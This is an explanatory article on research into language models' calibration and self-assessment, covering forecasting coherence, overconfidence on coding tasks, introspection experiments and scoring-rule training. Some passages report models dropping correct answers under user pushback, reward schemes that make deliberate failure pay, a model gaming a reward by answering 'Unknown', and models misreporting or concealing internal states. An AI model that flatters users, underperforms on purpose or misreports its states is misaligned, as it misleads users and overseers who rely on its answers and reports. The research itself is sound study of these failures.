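Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, answered forecasting questions, judged contested opinions from an online forum, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. Each model did each task under three kinds of instructions, and M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. M averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for paper decisions. Oddly, the three exceptions were all paper decisions in which the instructions told the model to hold to its first view.

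He et al. interpret a positive M as entrenchment, a tendency to move further towards whatever one already believes. A positive M could also come from miscalibrated starting beliefs, since even a coherent agent's changes of mind will in fact be unpredictable only if its starting beliefs are calibrated. Suppose an underconfident model starts at 60% on claims that are true 90% of the time, and at 40% on claims that are true 10% of the time. If reasoning brings it closer to the truth, its higher beliefs will rise and its lower ones will fall, so M will be positive. The forecasting results count against this explanation, because the combinations with larger M had worse Brier scores. At an M of about 0.04, the models did worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have.

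Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite fault when models received new data. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments over ten rounds to find, for example, the best solvent and temperature for a chemical reaction, and saw the results after each round. Another model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they gave to each option being part of the best combination.

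The researchers first corrected a flaw in the score. Suppose the second model misreads a belief of 60% as 70%, then reads it correctly in the next round. The belief will seem to have fallen by 10 points. High readings therefore tend to come before apparent falls, which makes M negative even for a perfect Bayesian. Akke and colleagues replaced the usual formula with

M = Cov(Δbₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁),

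where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together, and Δbₜ is the change from round t to the next. The reading bₜ₋₁ comes from the round before the change begins, so an error in it does not affect the measured change.

The corrected score was still negative. The models overreacted to new results with or without chemical names and descriptions in the prompt, and their first update was about three times as large as later ones. Reading errors of this kind push M down, so they can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found. The two findings are compatible because He and colleagues' models were reasoning without new data, while these models received a few noisy results each round.

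A model may give poor probabilities even when evidence moves them in the right direction. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models received up to 16 pieces of evidence about a scientific hypothesis. The probability they gave the correct verdict clearly rose in 19 of 21 combinations of model and field. But the model that responded most to the evidence, a version of Qwen3, had the worst Brier score.

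### Coding tasks and one-dollar contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on how confident language models are of success before they attempt a task.

In the first, they asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. The instructions warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake, but every model still overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail (AUROC above 0.5). More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to make this distinction better, but there was no such trend among the Llama and GPT models.

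In the second experiment, the researchers offered each model contracts in series of nine. If the model accepted a contract, it earned $1 for solving a programming task and lost $1 for failing. The researchers used 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. For two later models, they replaced the tasks that did not fit these groups. Each model went through all 2⁹ = 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model would break even on average by accepting every contract or by declining every one. With perfect foresight, it would average 50 cents per contract offered.

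Within each series, the models could see the earlier contracts, answers and results, but they used this feedback very differently. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, kept accepting too many contracts and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat, and by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers, so its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. But after eight contracts, every model's average estimate was still above 50%.

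The models became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve, so most of the extra profit came from accepting fewer contracts. For example, suppose a model can solve half the tasks it is offered, and it earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. It estimates its chance of success at above 80% for 70% of the tasks it can solve and 40% of those it can't. If it accepts every contract, it breaks even. If it accepts only those with estimates above 80%, it earns an average of 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.15, or 15 cents per contract offered.

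### Rational choices from bad estimates

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models' choices made sense given their estimates. For each level of earnings, they looked for a threshold estimate above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the choices.

A contract with a success probability of p has an expected profit of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars, so an agent that cares only about expected profit will accept whenever p is above 50%. The models were more cautious. Suppose a model that has earned nothing so far is indifferent when its estimate is 70%. If we give a gain of $1 a value of 1 and no change a value of 0, the value v of losing $1 must satisfy

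0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × v = 0,

so v is about −2.3. The model is averse to risk, since losing a dollar matters to it more than twice as much as gaining one.

The researchers used this method to work out a full utility function for each model. They count it as a sign of rationality that every function rises with wealth, but any thresholds between 0 and 1 produce a rising function. The evidence of rationality is how consistently the models kept to their thresholds.

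Now suppose a model gives an 80% chance of success to tasks that it solves only half the time. It values each contract at 60 cents before allowing for risk, accepts them all, and makes nothing on average. Every acceptance was a good choice according to its own probabilities. The model is coherent but not calibrated, like Dawid's forecaster when she has a bad model of the weather.

The resemblance is only partial. The contracts tested whether a model's choices were consistent with its estimates, but Andrews and Sarkar's results suggest that the estimates themselves may be inconsistent. The models should also have learned more from failure. A coherent agent that lost half of its contracts would usually lower its next estimate, unless it regarded the tasks as independent.

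### Confidence during long tasks

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, omitting one because of a technical problem. Each task requires repairing a real software project. A model could use its tools, for example to run a command, up to 70 times per task. It estimated its chance of success after each use and again after submitting its work.

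All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. In just four of the ten models, the final estimates distinguished successes from failures significantly better than the first ones did. The Sonnet models got better at this in the early steps, when their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve. Later, their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they would fail, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

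Kaddour and colleagues tested later models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the first agent's chance of success at several points during the work and again after reading the finished repair.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
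| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Here the estimates fell during the work, whereas the Sonnet models' estimates had risen. The tasks were harder, and an agent watching another agent's attempt may notice difficulties that the one doing the work misses. But the drop was hardly informative, because confidence fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. Claude Opus 4.5 even became underconfident three quarters of the way through. The second agent became confident again when it saw a finished repair.

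Estimates made before the work began were slightly better at separating successes from failures than estimates made afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the second agent from how hard the task was. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the repair depended on an exact technical name it could not look up. After seeing a tidy repair, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

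Telling the second agent to look for bugs reduced the average calibration gap from 42 to 30 points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude. For GPT, the instruction lowered confidence in both good and bad repairs. Recalibrating the original estimates instead reduced the gap to 1 point.

### What happens when a user objects?

A model may state a sensible confidence in an answer and then abandon the answer as soon as someone questions it. Saadat and Nemzer gave four models 200 math and reasoning problems. After each answer, right or wrong, they replied "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another.

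| Model | Correct at first | Correct after "Are you sure?" | Correct after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked whether it was sure, GPT-5.2 replaced 72 correct answers with wrong ones and corrected only 6 mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed few answers when asked the same question, but when told it was wrong, it gave up 93 correct answers and corrected 11 mistakes.

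Changing one's mind after an objection can be rational. A model might be 65% sure of its answer and believe that users are four times as likely to say "You are wrong!" after a wrong answer as after a right one. By Bayes' rule, the objection should then lower its odds of being right from 65 to 35 to 65 to 140, a credence of about 32%. In this experiment, however, the objection came after every answer, so it carried no information about whether the answer was right. A model that abandoned most of its correct answers was treating the user as far more reliable than the user was.

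Saadat and Nemzer also asked the models to state their confidence from 1 to 100. They added this number to a model's score if the answer was right and subtracted it if wrong. They call the total a calibration score, but it mostly reflects accuracy and rewards exaggeration. If an answer has a probability p of being right, stating x earns x(2p − 1) on average, so the best policy is to say 100 whenever p is above one half. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13,795 and would have scored 13,800 by saying 100 every time.

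GPT-5.2 would have scored 6,600 if it had always reported a confidence of 100, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have scored 6,200. They scored 8,543 and 7,876, which is possible only if they gave their correct answers higher confidence on average than their wrong ones. So both models could partly tell which of their answers were right, but they still gave up correct answers when a user objected.

### Newer models

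Stronger models have since replaced those that Kaddour and colleagues tested. The September 2026 studies of coherence and of reactions to new data include some of these newer models and still find departures from Bayesian reasoning. Neither study measures how well a model predicts its own success on a task.

A newer model may look better calibrated just because it succeeds more often. After doing the work, GPT-5.2 Codex estimated its chance of success at 73% on average, but it succeeded 35% of the time. A successor that gave the same average estimate and succeeded 73% of the time would not be overconfident on average on those tasks, even if it was no better at telling good repairs from bad ones. On harder tasks, it could be as overconfident as before. A fair comparison needs a separate measure of discrimination and tasks that each model solves about equally often, which is how Barkan and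 colleagues chose their contracts.

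## What makes a model's assessment of itself more dependable?

A language model's 80% confidence rating for an answer may depend on an internal signal about how the model reached that answer. It may also come from general knowledge about which questions are hard, or from how people in the training data talk about confidence. A model with only general knowledge has no advantage over an outside observer, and its ratings may not reflect failures specific to that model.

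### Can a model report its internal states?

Conversation alone can't show whether a model is describing its own state or making up something plausible. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem by planting a state in the model and then asking about it. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. To get a pattern for the concept of bread, for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

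A trial counted as a success only if the model named the right concept and reported the injection before mentioning that concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own reply. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injected patterns also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes can't explain the result.

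In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model's reply to be a random word and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey had injected the matching activation pattern before the reply, the model more often answered that it had meant the word, sometimes with an invented reason. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, but the answer that it had meant the word was still false, because the model had not chosen it.

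Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but the activations were left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could tell an injection from a normal trial, as Claude had, but they often reported an injection when only the prompt was odd. They could not reliably tell the two apart even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers. The models may have noticed only that something was unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly argues that models can detect an anomaly without being able to say what it is. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey tested.

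A model can also judge what it knows without inspecting the knowledge itself. Lindsey cites a case study in which the mechanism for recognising a familiar name seemed to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about the person. Recognising a name is a good enough sign of knowledge to be useful, but it can also make a model confident that it knows where a famous chemist went to school when it doesn't.

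### Does a model predict itself better than others can?

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the hypothesis that a model has privileged access, meaning it can use information about its own workings that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour. The standard test is to train two models on the same records of how one of them behaves, then check whether that model predicts its own behaviour better than the other model does.

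Felix Binder and colleagues found such an advantage in 2024. Critics replied that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which models judged temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. According to the survey, the models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that the outsider did as well as the model itself when the standard test was run on two models with 8 billion parameters each.

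Some evidence also supports privileged access. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models, even stronger ones.

The advantage in predicting correctness seems to depend on the subject. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from activations whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes that used another model's activations on the same question did about as well as probes that used the model's own. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a sign that one would succeed was usually a sign that the other would too. The researchers therefore looked at questions that only one of the two got right, where a model's own activations had an advantage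 of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. A likely reason is that models memorise different facts, while a hard calculation is hard for all of them.

If the advantage is this small, an outsider can predict most of a model's failures. A model can still learn to predict them itself with enough feedback.

### Training with a scoring rule

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts, which makes it what statisticians call a proper scoring rule. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used it to train a language model by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The model gave an answer and a confidence q. It earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between q and that result. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward is

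p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.49 if it reports 70%, 0.45 if it reports 90% and 0.40 if it reports 100%. When q equals p, the average reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A forecaster who makes this calculation uses her own credence for p, so she will announce that credence however inaccurate it is. During training, though, the reward depends on actual results. A model that outputs 90% confidence but succeeds 70% of the time loses reward, so training pushes its stated confidence down.

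Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They then tested the model on those questions and on six other sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration gap | AUROC | Gap on other sets | AUROC on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 | 40 points | 0.54 |
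| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 | 46 points | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 | 21 points | 0.68 |

Training with the Brier score barely reduced accuracy. It also improved discrimination, which is how well the model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Recalibrating the confidence figures while keeping their order could not have done this. The stated confidence of the model trained only for right answers did not separate the two at all.

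The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. With the Brier score alone, a model that has a 70% chance of being right and honestly says so loses 0.21 on average. It loses nothing if it gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states a confidence of 0%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small Qwen model with this reward. The model's accuracy fell to almost zero, and it learned to give replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

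Another experiment combined a reward for right answers with a Brier penalty of double weight. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right then earns p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by deliberately failing questions it would probably get wrong. On modified HotpotQA questions, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. Accuracy hardly changed on one set of mathematics problems but collapsed on another.

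### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams, and argue that training and testing both reward bluffing. Of the ten influential tests they examine in an appendix, only one gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. They repeat the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

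"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 and should abstain.

This remedy is closely related to Damani and colleagues' Brier-based reward. Suppose an examiner marks one answer under every threshold from 0 to 100%, and treats a stated confidence of c as a decision to answer wherever the threshold is below c. If each threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one loses c², the same as under Damani and colleagues' reward. Tan and colleagues prove that no weighted average of this kind gives a model a reason to fail on purpose or misstate its confidence.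 In their experiments, models that earned reward only for right answers were generally the most overconfident.

### Training a model to decline tasks

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. They ran each model five times on every problem. They labelled a mathematics problem solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question solvable if at least three were. During reinforcement learning, the model received a reward of +1 when its decision matched the label and −1 when it did not.

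Training a model to judge its ability can damage that ability. When Yang and colleagues trained models to reproduce the labels, the models kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept about 100% in both. The researchers retested each model's abilities after training because a model that has become worse at mathematics should decline more problems.

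The decisions' score runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to both choices, so a model can't do well by attempting everything. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science.

Some of the skill carried over to new material. On an unfamiliar set of mathematics problems, the model trained on mathematics attempted 91% of the easiest and 6% of the hardest. On 722 programming problems, training on mathematics or science raised two models' scores from about 0.4 to about 0.6. Each model's decisions about which problems to attempt also followed its own success rate more closely than an unrelated model's, so the models had learned more than which problems are hard in general. However, an outsider trained on the same labels might have learned as much, so this is not evidence of privileged access.

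A model may decide to attempt a problem even when a single attempt will probably fail. A mathematics problem that the model solves on one try in five has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of being solved at least once in five tries, and so of counting as solvable. A model that predicts this does best to attempt the problem. The trained models attempted between 83% and 92% of the programming problems, though a single attempt succeeded only 57% to 68% of the time. A yes-or-no decision also has a fixed threshold, so someone for whom failure is very harmful would want a probability instead.

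### Predictors outside the model

A company can also leave the model as it is and train a separate predictor of whether each answer is right. Because calibration on average can hide opposite errors on different subjects, some researchers ask for multicalibration, which is calibration within many groups at once, including groups that overlap. If f(X) is the forecast for case X, and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, then for every forecast v and every group g on the list,

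E[Y | f(X) = v and X is in g] = v.

Dawid's forecaster is certain that she will pass tests like these. A multicalibration method uses labelled answers to correct a predictor until it passes them, to within some tolerance. For each combination of a group and a forecast, the method multiplies the squared gap between forecast and accuracy by the share of cases affected. Where this product is largest, it replaces the forecast with the observed accuracy, which lowers the Brier score on the labelled data by the same amount. It then repeats the process, because a correction for one group can worsen calibration for another.

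Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, grouped a model's answers by its written reasoning as well as by the topic of the question. A second model answered questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Grouping by topic alone can hide miscalibration. In one example, answers about computer security with forecasts between 70% and 80% had an average forecast of 76% and an accuracy of 75%. But only 50% were right when the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning, and 91% were right when it had not.

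They tested the method on Qwen3-8B's answers to four sets of questions. The table gives Brier scores on answers they had not used to fit the corrections.

| Corrections | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Same for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
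| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding reasoning to topics lowered the score by 4.5% to 15.0%. The simplest correction, which uses neither topics nor reasoning, produced the largest improvement in every column.

The predictor needs the written reasoning to differ in some regular way between right and wrong answers, even if that reasoning isn't a true account of how the model reached its answer. Fedorova and colleagues also never use the predictor to reward the model, so the model isn't rewarded for disguising its reasoning.

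### When the tasks change

Multicalibration holds for cases like the labelled ones. If new tasks only mix the listed groups in different proportions, the predictor stays calibrated, because it was calibrated within each group. The guarantee fails if accuracy changes within a group. Suppose answers with hesitant reasoning are right 50% of the time on trivia, and the predictor has learned to predict 50%. If people start asking about politics, where such answers are right 30% of the time, its forecasts for them will be 20 points too high until someone collects new labels. The same problem arises whenever a forecaster's model leaves out something important.

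Fedorova and colleagues found that each predictor worked best on the set of questions used to fit it, though predictors that used reasoning still worked fairly well on other sets. They suggest that signs of trouble in the reasoning may mean similar things in different fields. Damani and colleagues' model, trained with a scoring rule, was also much less well calibrated on other sets of questions, though still better calibrated than the untrained model.

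### Mistakes and misreports

A model that states 90% confidence but succeeds half the time may be overestimating its chances, or it may represent them correctly and report something else. Lindsey warns that a model with real access to its own states might learn to conceal or misrepresent them.

A model can misreport its own states without aiming to deceive. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B reported only 10.8% of injected patterns at one strength. The researchers suspected it had learned to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse some requests. When they removed the activation pattern associated with refusal, it reported 63.8%, though false reports also rose from 0% to 7.3%. If the researchers are right, the model had detected many of the injections it denied.

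Injection experiments can help separate mistakes from misreports, because the researcher knows what state the model is in. Scoring rules penalise an unjustified 90% equally whether it is mistaken or insincere. But they work only for claims that someone can check, such as whether an answer is right, and they provide little evidence about a model's aims. They can also miss deliberate failure, because a model that fails on purpose and states a confidence of 0% is perfectly calibrated. Yang and colleagues' labels have the same weakness, because a model that held back on all five attempts would be labelled as unable to solve the problem.

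An outside predictor can be accurate about an insincere model, as long as the model's failures follow the same pattern as in the labelled data, but it doesn't show why the model's own figure was wrong. Probes come closer to showing this because they read the activations directly. Ashuach and colleagues cite research showing that a model's activations can encode the right answer even when its reply is wrong. If a probe with a good record gives an answer a 40% chance and the model's stated confidence is 90%, the model may be misreporting. The information may also be present in its activations but play no part in producing the 90% figure.
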